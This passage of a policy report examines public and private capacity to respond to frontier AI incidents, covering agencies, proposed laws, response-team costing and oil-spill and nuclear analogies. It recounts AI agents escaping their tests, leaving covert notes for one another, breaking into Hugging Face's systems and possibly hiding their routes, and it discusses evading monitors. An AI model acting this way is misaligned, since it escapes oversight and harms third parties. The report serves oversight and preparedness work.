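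The Council can authorise a non-EU country's access for at most a year at a time, and only if the country has prepared adequately on its own and the support fits EU foreign policy. It admitted Ukraine in June 2026. In the same month, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Implementing Decision* (2026) would have renewed Moldova's access for another year.

ENISA's staffing may be the Reserve's least visible weakness. Only four permanent posts support the work, and most of the team have temporary contracts tied to the Commission's funding. ENISA says this makes it hard to recruit senior people and leads to high turnover. Even with 47 firms, the Reserve could respond slowly if the officials who know how to activate them have left.

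### The Cyber Safety Review Board

Response teams rarely have time to find out why an incident was possible. The United States tried to give that job to a separate body, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which President Biden ordered in 2021 and the Department of Homeland Security launched in February 2022. About fifteen officials and private experts served part-time. The board's purpose was similar to that of the National Transportation Safety Board, but it had no subpoena power and no comparable staff of investigators.

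It published three reports:

- In July 2022 it examined the flaw in Log4j, a piece of free software inside countless other products. It warned that vulnerable copies would remain in use for a decade or longer.
- In August 2023 it described how Lapsus$, a loose group that included teenagers, had broken into large companies with simple methods such as hijacking phone numbers. It urged companies to stop relying on login codes sent by text message.
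- In April 2024 it investigated how Chinese hackers had used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of senior US officials. It called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate.

The report on Microsoft is the best evidence that such a board can work. Microsoft had published a theory of how the hackers got the key, and later realised that it had no evidence for an important part of the theory. It corrected the public account only in March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about its plans to do so. An ordinary response firm, whose contract keeps its findings private, could not have applied that pressure.

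The board had limits too. Biden's order told it to begin with the SolarWinds hack, in which Russian intelligence got into several federal agencies, but the board never published a review of that case. Several members worked for technology or security companies, so they might have to judge a competitor or a customer. The board also depended on companies' cooperation because it had no subpoena power. The department asked Congress to grant that power, but the board never received it.

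The board's work stopped in January 2025, when the new administration dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees. The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign against American telephone companies, and it never published its findings. A board that exists by executive order, and whose members a minister can dismiss in a day, may not last long enough to finish an important investigation.

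The EU's Cyber Solidarity Act lets ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, review a major incident and report on its main causes, but only if the Commission or the EU's network of crisis authorities asks and the member states concerned approve. A government that handled an incident badly could therefore block the review. At the end of 2025, ENISA was still drafting the procedure.

### Why organisations call, and why they don't

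People in this field usually attribute teams' success to trust between individuals. FIRST makes new teams earn that trust by requiring existing members to sponsor them. Moldova's experience also fits this view, since it had received two missions from the European rapid response teams before it asked for the Reserve. But politics can break personal trust. FIRST suspended Huawei's team in 2019 because of US export rules, and Russian and Belarusian teams in 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine. An international network for AI incidents would face the same pressure, possibly just when Chinese and American developers most needed to warn each other.

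Voluntary reporting encourages frankness, and CERT/CC could hardly have started any other way, but a team that relies on it will probably miss most incidents. When FBI agents secretly entered the systems of the Hive ransomware group in 2022 and saw its list of victims, they found that only about 20 per cent had reported to law enforcement. Ransomware victims have unusual reasons to keep quiet, so the share could be higher for other incidents. Legal protection for those who share information can also be fragile. Axios' *Another round of layoffs hits cyber defense agency* (2025) noted that Congress had let the programme for sharing threat data lapse, and lawmakers revived it only temporarily a month later.

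The evidence for rehearsal is better, although much of it comes from failures. When the WannaCry worm hit British hospitals in May 2017, the health department had a response plan but had not tested it locally. Britain's National Audit Office found that it was not immediately clear who should lead the response, and hospitals reported the attack to several different bodies. With email down, some staff used WhatsApp on their own phones. A rehearsal would have exposed these problems without the harm of a real attack. ENISA ran many activation exercises in 2025, but they are too recent to show whether they make a difference.

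Who takes part in a drill matters as much as how often it happens. Britain also vets firms that run cyber incident exercises, but NI Cyber Security Centre's *New scheme ready for Cyber Incident Exercising providers* notes that the scheme excludes incidents spanning several organisations. If a developer's AI agent entered another organisation's server, both organisations could have passed their own exercises and still not know whom to call at the other.

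Victims are probably more willing to ask for help from a response team that is separate from enforcement. In 2023 the NCSC agreed with Britain's data protection regulator that it would seek a victim's consent before passing on information shared in confidence. The regulator said it would consider lower fines for organisations that engaged with the NCSC. Both measures are sensible, though nobody has shown how many more victims asked for help because of them.

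The evidence is clearer that police work can conflict with recovery. In July 2021, criminals used software from the company Kaseya to lock the computers of up to 1,500 businesses. The FBI obtained a key that could unlock them but held it for almost three weeks, partly because it was planning an operation against the gang. Meanwhile, the victims had to rebuild their systems or do without them, and the gang's servers went offline before the FBI could act. The delay may have been a reasonable risk, since a successful operation could have spared future victims. But a business with locked computers would want help from a responder whose only job was to restore its systems.

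## Government capacity for AI incidents

An American frontier developer that asked the federal government for help in December 2026 could reach people who investigate break-ins and people who test AI models. The two groups work for different agencies, and the developer might have to bring them together itself.

### Who would answer in the United States

The first call would go to CISA's round-the-clock line or to the FBI, as in any cyber incident. Both can send people, but their procedures are mostly designed for incidents involving an attacker. It is unclear which of them would take the case if an AI agent paid the wrong supplier or moved a robot arm without breaking into anyone's computer.

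Much of the government's knowledge of frontier models is at NIST. The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute there in 2023 and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an order of 29 September replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and by mid-October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). A developer's emergency contact list from August would therefore have the old name. CAISSI tests models under voluntary agreements and works on standards. Its staff could tell a responder what a model can do, but they have no legal power to enter a company.

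Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, the federally funded research centre that houses CERT/CC, launched an AI Security Incident Response Team in 2023. Despite its name, the team is best suited to handling flaws. It takes reports of weaknesses in AI systems, analyses them and coordinates repairs with the makers. It would be a good place to report a fault in widely used agent software that affected hundreds of companies, but a developer with an uncontrolled agent on its research cluster would need other help.

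In July 2025, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which included steps to improve this. The plan called for NIST to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries so that response teams' standards and equipment cover AI. The equipment includes "fly-away kits", the portable tools that responders take to a victim's site. The plan also called for CISA to revise its playbooks so that an agency's security chief consults its chief AI officer and NIST's centre. It also proposed a centre, led by the Department of Homeland Security, for sharing information about AI threats.

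Adding AI incidents to the work of existing teams is sensible, but the equipment responders bring will be of limited use inside a frontier developer, because they need the company's own machines to run an unreleased model. A signed access agreement would get them there faster than better equipment would.

President Trump announced another body, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October 2026. According to the statement quoted in ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026), it will coordinate the federal effort to keep America ahead in AI and protect Americans' interests. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) adds that it will handle engagement with industry and public groups. The quoted statement mentions neither responders nor a way to report incidents. The White House task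 force demanded transparency after Anthropic's October disclosures, but a working process also needs a reporting threshold, a deadline and a named office that can be reached at night. Developers should get those three details from the Force in writing before they have an incident to report.

The administration would rather cooperate with developers than regulate them. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised this preference when the White House presented the executive order and industry accord. This leaves room for standing arrangements that need no new law. For example, CISA's staff need a company's consent to examine its systems. So a developer's lawyers could agree on the consent terms with CISA now, including which machines are off limits, and add CAISSI's staff to the same document.

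### The ten voluntary practices

The most detailed federal advice is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It is meant mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though it may also suit companies that deploy such agents. The stages and practices in the table come from the guidance, and the last column adds suggestions for where outsiders could help.

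| Stage | Practice | Possible outside help |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls | Attacks on the test environment before agents run in it |
| Prepare | 2. Build organisational and personnel readiness | Audits, evaluations and joint drills |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | People reading a random sample of transcripts |
| Detect | 4. Validate and secure monitors | Attempts to evade the monitors |
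| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence | Forensic firms and AI specialists |
| Respond | 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | Cloud companies that can cut access or cancel keys |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | A second opinion on the restart |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties | A tested list of contacts |
| Report | 9. Notify government | Counsel who know the thresholds |
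| Report | 10. Share information publicly | Independent investigators |

The technical controls under the first practice correspond closely to the failures of summer 2026. The agencies want developers to discard computing infrastructure after one use where possible, and to restrict communication between agents to intended channels. OpenAI's agents had left one another notes on a shared software server for weeks. The agencies also tell developers to look for places where an agent could store a copy of model weights or run a model unmonitored. They want network access to go through a monitored gateway, with a strict list of permitted destinations where possible.

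Developers should also give agents instructions that state the task's scope and limits. Better instructions might have prevented Claude's false murder tip, but nobody can list every harmful action in advance, so the guidance combines instructions with technical limits. Under the guidance, developers should expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations.

As another control, developers should write a policy that specifies a response to each of several defined scenarios, and build software that enforces it automatically. Outsiders could help write the policy and test whether the software enforces it. The agencies also want people and AI systems to attack the controls before the developer relies on them. AI systems should do this only where they could not harm critical systems if they strayed outside the task.

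Under the second practice, developers set severity criteria, run drills and create a channel for outsiders to report incidents. They also partner with independent external auditors and evaluators (practice 2.4). According to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026), the auditors' job is to assess a company's controls and its monitoring of agent tests. This is assurance work, and an audit contract does not oblige the auditor to help during an incident, although an auditor who has spent a month studying a developer's monitoring would be very useful on the first day. The auditor is also not the right person to lead a later investigation into why the monitoring failed. A developer could therefore satisfy 2.4 and still need separate agreements with a responder and an investigator.

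Johnson also reports that critics ask why Anthropic and OpenAI rely so heavily on a few small research organisations, such as METR and Redwood, for this work when established incident response firms are available. The criticism is fair for network forensics and containment, but weaker for questions about an agent's motives, which call for AI specialists.

The guidance warns against relying only on AI systems to supervise other AI systems. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on AI monitors because of the volume of data. Executives should also take part in decisions to pause or restart a project, after staff have told them the risks. An outside team needs to know who these executives are, because an engineer on the night shift may not be able to authorise a shutdown that costs millions of dollars.

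Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The agencies did include coordination with affected parties and a channel for victims' reports, but the guidance is voluntary, and a victim depends on a developer it may never have heard of to follow it. A government could reduce that dependence by publishing a parallel guide for victims that explains how to recognise an agent, which records to save and which office can find out whose agent it was.

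The NSA strongly encourages every organisation that uses advanced AI to adopt the practices. Much of the advice about training environments would not apply to a manufacturer with one AI assistant, but the company could use the limits on access, the drills and the reporting channel.

### The NIST workshop on roles and gaps

In November NIST published Internal Report 8621 on its workshop of 14 May 2026, which had more than 400 participants. The workshop took place two days after OpenAI's agents began leaving notes for one another. NIST had said that it would inform the agency's work on the AI Action Plan. One panel discussed roles and responsibilities in the era of AI agents, with speakers from Hugging Face, NIST, the Cloud Security Alliance and MITRE (a non-profit that runs research centres for the government), but none from a frontier developer.

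According to NIST, the report examines current practice, existing guidelines, gaps in preparedness and response, and who is responsible for what. Its areas for future work include monitoring, evidence collection, information sharing, and clearer coordination among model developers, deployers and users. Coordination matters most for outside help, because if a bank's agent runs on a developer's model and damages a supplier, any of the three companies could reasonably expect another to hire the investigators. A contract can settle this between the bank and the developer, but the supplier is not a party to it. Default rules would help. For instance, they could make the operator that launched the agent responsible for stopping it, and the model developer responsible for preserving its records and answering investigators' questions.

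NIST also plans to update its general incident response guide. Japan AISI considers that guide inadequate for cases where staff cannot observe why a system made a decision or cannot control its abnormal behaviour. Raunak and Cihon planned separate guidance on misuse and malfunction that would focus on harm to national security and public safety. These documents will help companies prepare, but they will not increase the number of responders on call.

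### Britain, the European Union and China

Britain divides responsibility much as the United States does. The National Cyber Security Centre handles serious cyber incidents and vets private responders, while the AI Security Institute, part of the government's science and technology department, tests frontier models. The institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025, so it is one of the few public bodies that could supply several AI specialists at once. It depends on developers' voluntary cooperation. The cyber centre would probably lead the response to an AI incident with the institute advising, and the two could rehearse this without a new law.

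The EU has stronger powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Providers that refuse risk fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, the office's powers are regulatory, and it has no team to contain AI agents.

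*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes how China is extending the four phases of its emergency system (prevent, warn, respond and recover) to advanced AI. The system already covers floods, epidemics and industrial accidents. In late 2025, the concrete mechanisms for AI prevention and warning were still under development. The paper suggests building them from the safety frameworks of frontier developers, with tests for dangerous capabilities before deployment and safeguards planned in advance for each level of risk. Since November 2025, China's cyber incident rules have required operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents within one hour.

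| | Cyber responders | Public experts on frontier models | Power over a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | CISA and the FBI | CAISSI | Little specific to AI at federal level |
| United Kingdom | National Cyber Security Centre and vetted firms | AI Security Institute | Mostly voluntary cooperation |
| European Union | National teams and the Cybersecurity Reserve | AI Office and experts it appoints | Information, evaluation, restriction and fines |
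| China | National and local emergency teams | State laboratories and institutes | Extensive, through the party and the state |

An official plan is weak evidence that a government can respond to an AI incident. China's system probably gives officials the clearest authority to act, but authority alone is not enough to work out why a model misbehaved, and a company that fears punishment may delay calling them. Britain's experts know what to ask, but a developer may decline to answer. None of the four governments has shown publicly that it can send forensic analysts and model specialists to a frontier developer within a day.

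### Proposals for a national team

Proposals to fill this gap differ mainly in what the public body would do. It could advise, send people, investigate afterwards or give orders.

In 2023 the National AI Advisory Committee, a group of outside experts that advises the president, recommended a response team for AI modelled on the CERTs of cybersecurity. Like a CERT, the team would collect reports, recognise patterns and help those who ask. Its main weakness, which CERTs share, is that it would usually have no authority over a company that did not report an incident.

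*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* (Federation of American Scientists, 2025) proposes a much larger version of NIST's centre, with secure computing facilities for testing dangerous capabilities. It would give emergency assessments directly to the president and the National Security Council. The memo estimates that the centre would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run. It would be valuable when the White House needs to know within hours whether a developer's reassurances are credible, but somebody would still need to contain the incident.

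The pool of pre-vetted experts proposed for China comes closest to a standing arrangement. A company could call them in during an incident, but this would work only if someone paid the experts to be available and their employers agreed to release them.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes legal duties in three phases. Before deploying a frontier system, a provider must prepare a "national security case", a structured argument that the system does not threaten national security. If an incident then occurs, the provider must notify a government agency within 24 hours. In the last phase, the agency helps change the provider's security and safety procedures. Ortega defends each part by comparing it with civil nuclear power, aviation and hazardous life sciences research, where American law already imposes similar duties.

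This is the most complete of the proposals, but its duties begin only at deployment. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model inside OpenAI's own tests, so the duties Ortega proposes would not have covered the incident. Lawmakers could fix this by requiring the security case before a developer first gives a model tools and a network connection.

In Congress, Senator Ed Markey has proposed a federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks and companies' oversight failures (Johnson, *New bill would create federal investative body for AI-driven hacks*, 2026). A bipartisan bill would create a review board for both cyber and AI incidents, and lawmakers also want closer coordination between CISA and technology providers (DiMolfetta, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, 2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security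 order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). It would also require companies to report incidents (TechSpot, *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident sparks bipartisan bill*, 2026).

| Proposal | When the public body acts | Main role | What would probably still be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Advisory Committee's team | Someone reports an incident or asks for help | Advises and coordinates | Power over a silent company |
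| Federation of American Scientists' centre | The White House needs an assessment | Advises | Responders at the developer's site |
| Pre-vetted experts | A company calls them | Deploys | Access where nobody invites them |
| Ortega's regime | A provider reports within 24 hours | Compels notice and takes part in repairs | Responders, and cover before deployment |
| Senator Markey's board | An AI-driven attack has occurred | Investigates | Help while the attack continues |
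| AI Kill Switch Act | An emergency meets the bill's conditions | Compels a shutdown | A way to find out whose model it is |

During the break-in at Hugging Face, officials could not have sent a shutdown order to the right company, because nobody yet knew whose agents were responsible. A less burdensome power might have helped more. CISA could send the attacker's network addresses and times to every frontier developer and require each to search its agents' logs the same day. Developers would only have to answer yes or no, which would protect trade secrets, and after a yes the victim would know whom to call. The information-sharing centre in the Action Plan would be well placed to run this service. The check would fail if a developer's logs were incomplete or an agent had hidden its route, but even an uncertain match would narrow the search for the responsible company.

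The roles also conflict when one office holds them all. A developer will hesitate to call an adviser who can shut down its business, and responders should not investigate their own work. Congress could place a small response team in CISA, assign investigations to an independent board, and leave shutdown orders to a senior official who must give reasons to a court. The developer would then have to deal with three bodies, so the response team should be its single point of contact until the agents have stopped.

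### What a small team would need

The response team need not be large. Keeping one seat filled day and night takes about five people once leave and training are included. A desk with one cyber specialist and one AI specialist would therefore need ten. Suppose the government also wants to send out two teams of six at once, each with a relief team of the same size, which adds 24 people. At $400,000 each, including overheads, the 34 staff would cost $13.6 million a year, about a fifth of the lowest running cost in the Federation of American Scientists' memo. (These figures are illustrative, and the memo's centre would do much more besides.)

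Whether two teams are enough depends on how many incidents they accept. If each serious incident occupied one team for three weeks and 12 occurred each year at random times, both teams would already be busy when about one call in eight came in. With 24 incidents a year, the share would be more than one in four. With three teams and 12 incidents a year, all three would be busy for about 3 per cent of calls.

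Incidents will arrive unevenly. Over the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed that models had escaped their tests and reached real systems. Johnson reports that many of the companies' researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred. No government could send a team to each, so the staff at the desk need a simple rule for sorting calls. They might send people only if an agent is still active, has entered a critical service, or holds credentials that nobody has been able to cancel, and handle the rest by telephone.

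### Objections

Most people who know how to investigate a frontier model already have jobs that pay more than the government does. The standard federal pay scale stops just below $200,000 a year, and CISA is still trying to refill the posts it lost. The government could pay some specialists more under special rules, or retain university and industry experts as reservists, who would have security clearances and train for a week or two each year. But reservists bring conflicts of interest, since the best-qualified expert on one developer's agents may work for its rival. The team could give the affected developer an hour to object to particular people, but still make the final choice itself.

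The shortage also looks less severe if only some team members have to be experts on models. Much of the work of responding to a break-in is tracing network connections and cancelling credentials, which CISA's existing responders can do. A team of six might need only two or three AI specialists. The team would also need an AI model that can read the logs, runs on the government's own machines and was made by someone other than the affected developer.

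Developers have good reason to worry that a government team might leak trade secrets, or that an intelligence agency might learn of a capability or flaw and prefer to use it. The NSA, which helped write the October practices, also spies on foreign communications. The response agreement should therefore state that the government may use a developer's information only for the response, with narrow exceptions for threats to life.

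Too much government secrecy is also a risk. If officials classify the account of how an agent escaped, engineers at other companies cannot check for the same weakness. The team could issue a short technical warning, without the developer's name, before the classified report is finished. Cyber agencies routinely issue such warnings about new attacks.

Political control is the hardest objection to answer. A president could send the team to embarrass a company that opposed the administration, or keep it away from one that supported it. The Cyber Safety Review Board lost its members in a day, during an investigation, and the Super Intelligence Force is designed to be close to the president. Congress could protect a board by giving it fixed terms, its own budget and a duty to publish. It could also require a judge to review any shutdown order within, say, 48 hours. But shutting down a model that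 millions of people use is partly a political decision, and an elected government should answer for it. The official who orders an emergency stop should therefore have less protection than the investigators, whose findings should not depend on who is in office.

Existing cyber agencies might reasonably object that a new agency for AI incidents would duplicate their work. They already have hotlines, legal agreements and staff used to working at night, and a victim who has to choose between two hotlines may lose time. An AI unit inside CISA, with specialists on loan from CAISI, would be faster and cheaper to create than a new agency. Its forensic staff could work on ordinary cyber incidents between AI incidents.

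The case for a separate body depends on what future incidents look like. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, RAND, 2025) describes severe scenarios in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous general-purpose AI, with possibly catastrophic results for essential services. A cyber agency could not manage such a case alone if it also involved power cuts, bank payments and laboratory equipment. However, the best-known incidents of 2026 were mostly break-ins. The government should start with the unit in CISA, track the share of its calls that involve no break-in, and consider a separate agency if that share becomes large.

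## Shared, mandatory and insured capacity

A government team that triages its calls would turn most of them away, so developers and victims would still need private responders. Thousands of companies now use AI agents and may have to investigate them, so cyber response firms have a good reason to learn how to do these investigations. The market is less likely to produce people who can work on an unreleased model inside a frontier developer.

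### Why the market may fall short

Such work has few buyers. Suppose a firm keeps six specialists on call at $400,000 each per year, the staff cost assumed above for a government team. Twelve developers could split the annual bill of $2.4 million at $200,000 each. If only three sign up, each pays $800,000, and one of them may decide to wait to pay until it has an incident. The specialists would also want other work between incidents, most obviously testing the same developers' models, but that could disqualify them from investigating those models later.

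Severe incidents are rare, so the firm can't predict its income and buyers can't easily judge its quality. A higher fee also does little to increase supply in an emergency. If two developers want the same specialist in the same week, she goes to the higher bidder, and an agent's developer would probably outbid a small company whose servers the agent has entered. Developers also tend to buy too little help when others bear most of the damage, as the break-even calculation for retainers showed.

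OpenAI found advisers and investigators within days, which is some evidence on the other side. But it was rich and famous, and a smaller developer, or one that called after four others that month, might have waited much longer.

### Ten clients and one team

Suppose ten clients share a response team that can serve one client a month, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of needing it in any month. No client calls in 59.9 per cent of months (0.95^10), one calls in 31.5 per cent, and two or more call in 8.6 per cent, overloading the team. The chance of at least one overloaded month in a year is about 66 per cent. A second team would reduce the share of overloaded months from 8.6 to 1.2 per cent.

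Now suppose all ten clients use the same agent software, and a flaw in it makes them all call at once in one month out of a hundred.

| Clients calling in a month | Independent incidents only | With the common flaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.9% | 59.3% |
| One | 31.5% | 31.2% |
| Two | 7.5% | 7.4% |
| Three to ten | 1.2% | 2.1% |

The percentages hardly change, but in the bad month one team leaves nine clients waiting and two teams leave eight. With one team, the expected number of clients left waiting nearly doubles, and almost half of that number comes from the one bad month in a hundred. A client's own records would not reveal this risk, because its chance of needing help rises only from 5 to about 6 per cent.

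Serving all ten at once would take ten teams, and eight of them would have no calls in about 98 months out of 100. A commercial firm has no reason to pay for that, which is probably why NCC Group's retainer does not guarantee response times during such a surge. Frontier developers may be especially prone to surges, because when one discloses an escape, the others may search their own logs and find incidents from different months.

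The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect. If one flaw caused all ten incidents, the team's findings at the first client would save time at the other nine. The contract has to let responders share those technical findings with other clients immediately, which an ordinary confidentiality clause might not allow.

### Demand for responders in 2026

Cyber responders were busy at the end of 2026. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks, a security company, warned that security teams would need structural changes to handle the workload (Jones, *Agentic attacks, critical flaws fuel demand for incident response*, 2 December 2026). In August the company's threat intelligence team, Unit 42, had said that the first waves of attacks using AI agents had arrived and that organisations were unprepared for the next (Kapko, *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power*, 2026).

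Palo Alto Networks sells incident response, so it benefits from such warnings, but the trend it describes is plausible. Rising demand should eventually attract more people into the work. Until then, a frontier developer is competing for forensic staff with banks and hospitals that have had break-ins. Before signing a retainer, the developer should ask each firm how often in the past year it turned a client away or missed a promised response time.

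### Oil spills and nuclear accidents

Oil companies and nuclear operators also face rare disasters that mostly hurt other people. When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, response equipment took more than twelve hours to arrive. Under the local plan, it should have arrived within about five, but the barge that was supposed to carry it was out of service.

Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year. Owners of tankers and many oil facilities must plan for a worst-case spill and secure, by contract or other approved means, the private staff and equipment to clean it up. They must hold drills, some unannounced, and name a person with full authority to start the response. An owner without an approved plan generally may not handle oil. Tanker owners must also agree on rates with salvage and firefighting companies in advance, so that disputes over rates do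 not delay the response.

The Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010 tested these rules most severely. BP's plan for the Gulf of Mexico claimed that its contractors could recover nearly 500,000 barrels of oil a day. The well leaked for 87 days at a small fraction of that rate, and skimming boats collected about 3 per cent of the oil. The plan also discussed protecting walruses, which do not live in the Gulf, and listed a wildlife expert who had died in 2005. Other oil companies' plans repeated some of the same text. The law did bring in contractors with boats and staff, but nobody had read the plan critically before the government approved it.

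The spill also caused a surge in demand for response equipment. In June 2010 the Coast Guard and the Environmental Protection Agency temporarily suspended some response-time rules elsewhere in the country so that equipment could move to the Gulf.

BP had to design equipment to contain its well while the oil was flowing. In July 2010 ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell committed $1 billion to building such equipment in advance, and they formed the Marine Well Containment Company to keep it ready. The pool was voluntary, because the government did not require operators to show that they had access to containment equipment until later. But its members had a strong commercial reason to create it, since the government had halted deepwater drilling. Companies outside the pool can pay for access for a particular well.

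Nuclear operators made a similar arrangement after the 2011 Fukushima accident. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered every plant to prepare for a long loss of power and cooling, and to arrange help from off site. The operators jointly set up two equipment centres, near Memphis and Phoenix, that store pumps, generators and hoses. The plants have standard connections or adapters so the shared equipment fits.

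| | Oil spill contracts | Marine Well Containment Company | Nuclear equipment centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Varies by ship and facility | $1 billion committed at the start | Roughly $40 million to set up, by industry estimates |
| Promised response | For tankers in the busiest ports, equipment in three waves within 12, 36 and 60 hours | Starts moving within 24 hours, with weeks to install the full system | Equipment at any US plant within 24 hours |
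| Drills | Regular calls, tabletop exercises and equipment deployments | In 2012, crews lowered a capping device to a simulated well almost 7,000 feet down | In 2014, trial deliveries to two plants |
| Test in a real disaster | Deepwater Horizon, with poor results | None publicly known | None publicly known |

Two of the three arrangements have therefore been drilled well but have no known test in a disaster. They are also easier to maintain than an AI response team would be, because a pump can sit in a warehouse for ten years, while a specialist's knowledge of one model may be out of date within months. The nuclear operators' standard connections are probably the most useful idea to copy. If AI developers agreed on a common format for exporting agents' logs and a standard type of restricted account for visiting investigators, a shared team could start work at any developer on the first day.

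### Four designs for AI

Developers and governments could organise outside help for AI incidents in four main ways.

| Design | Who pays | Who may activate it | How it is most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate retainers | Each developer | The developer | Several developers have contracts for the same few specialists, and victims can't call any of them |
| Industry pool | Members, through annual fees and charges for use | Any member, and victims if the rules allow | A common flaw overwhelms it, or members don't trust it with their secrets |
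| Public reserve | Taxpayers, or developers through a levy | Officials, when a developer or victim asks | Approval is slow, or a new government cuts the budget |
| Legal duty to hold a contract | Each developer | The developer, and a regulator if the law allows | The contract satisfies an inspector but produces no help |

Separate retainers are the quickest design to start because a developer can sign one without anyone else's agreement. But they do little for a victim who doesn't know whose agent is in its network.

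A pool lets its members share the cost of responders' idle time. Under the assumptions above, two teams of six would cost $4.8 million a year, or $800,000 for each of the Frontier Model Forum's six members. The pool would have to employ its own staff, because OpenAI is unlikely to show its transcripts to an engineer on loan from Google. It should charge mostly through the annual fee, since a member that pays heavily for each call will put off calling. It should also take calls from victims, though members may resist this because the pool would then be collecting evidence against the companies that fund it.

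Competitors that cooperate also have to worry about antitrust law. OpenAI's June 2026 policy blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, calls for legal certainty so that developers can collaborate on safety, including by sharing what they learn from incidents. An industry pool would benefit from the same legal certainty.

A public reserve could serve victims best. The EU Cybersecurity Reserve already pays private responders to help victims, though only in certain sectors. American oil law has a better model for cases where nobody knows who is responsible. Congress created a fund, financed largely by a tax on oil, that lets officials start cleaning up a spill at once and recover the money from the polluter later. A similar fund for AI incidents could have paid for Hugging Face's forensic work in July and later recovered the money from OpenAI.

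In the surge example, all ten clients could comply with the legal duty by holding valid contracts with the same team, but nine would get no immediate help in the month of the common flaw. To prevent this, a regulator would have to count teams as well as contracts and limit how many clients may rely on each team. Developers could meet the duty by joining a pool, which would give the pool a steady income and make its capacity easier to inspect.

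### What current law and the main proposals require

No law in force appears to require a frontier developer to retain outside responders. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, but a developer can comply by describing how its own staff do this. The European rules require reports, and the federal guidance of October 2026 is voluntary.

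The main federal bill is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House in July. Its sponsors include Democrat Lori Trahan. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed it in September as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

The bill sorts developers into three tiers. Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations would have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Unlike SB 53, the bill counts loss of control even if nobody is hurt, so it would probably have covered the Hugging Face break-in, but it does not define "loss of control". A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to publish a safety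 framework and hire an independent auditor every year. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to retain a licensed verification organisation to assess its safeguards continuously.

The bill entitles the verifier to prompt access to unredacted records, staff and systems, the access an outside responder would need most, but the verifier's job is to write assessments. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the sponsors' account of the whole bill, lists no duty to retain anyone to help during an incident. It does describe a power for the commerce secretary to suspend, initially for 45 days, a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary could therefore order a developer to stop its agents even if neither the secretary nor the developer had anyone to find the copies or passwords the agents had left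 elsewhere.

A future regulator could fill this gap without another act of Congress. Under the bill, a new under secretary of commerce would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and these must address how developers respond to critical safety incidents. The under secretary could plausibly require a tested contract with outside responders. Because the bill requires developers to comply with their own frameworks, a developer that let its contract lapse could then face a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

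The bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. A state law requiring developers to contract with responders might survive because it covers none of these subjects, but a developer would probably argue otherwise in court.

OpenAI has supported many of the same ideas. In its June blueprint, it called for annual independent audits, incident reporting, grants to help new assessment organisations develop, and public investment in "rapid response systems". Its proposed minimum requirements for developers do not include a contract with outside responders. The proposed incident reports would have covered deployed models, but most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face a month later were running on an unreleased model.

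OpenAI has since asked for more. In September it called for mandatory testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluation before deployment, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* drew on the Hugging Face incident to call for stronger incident response. It also said governments should require developers, companies that host models, deployers and users to secure the systems they control. This rule is reasonable, but a company that secures its own systems well may still have no responders to send when its agent gets into someone else's.

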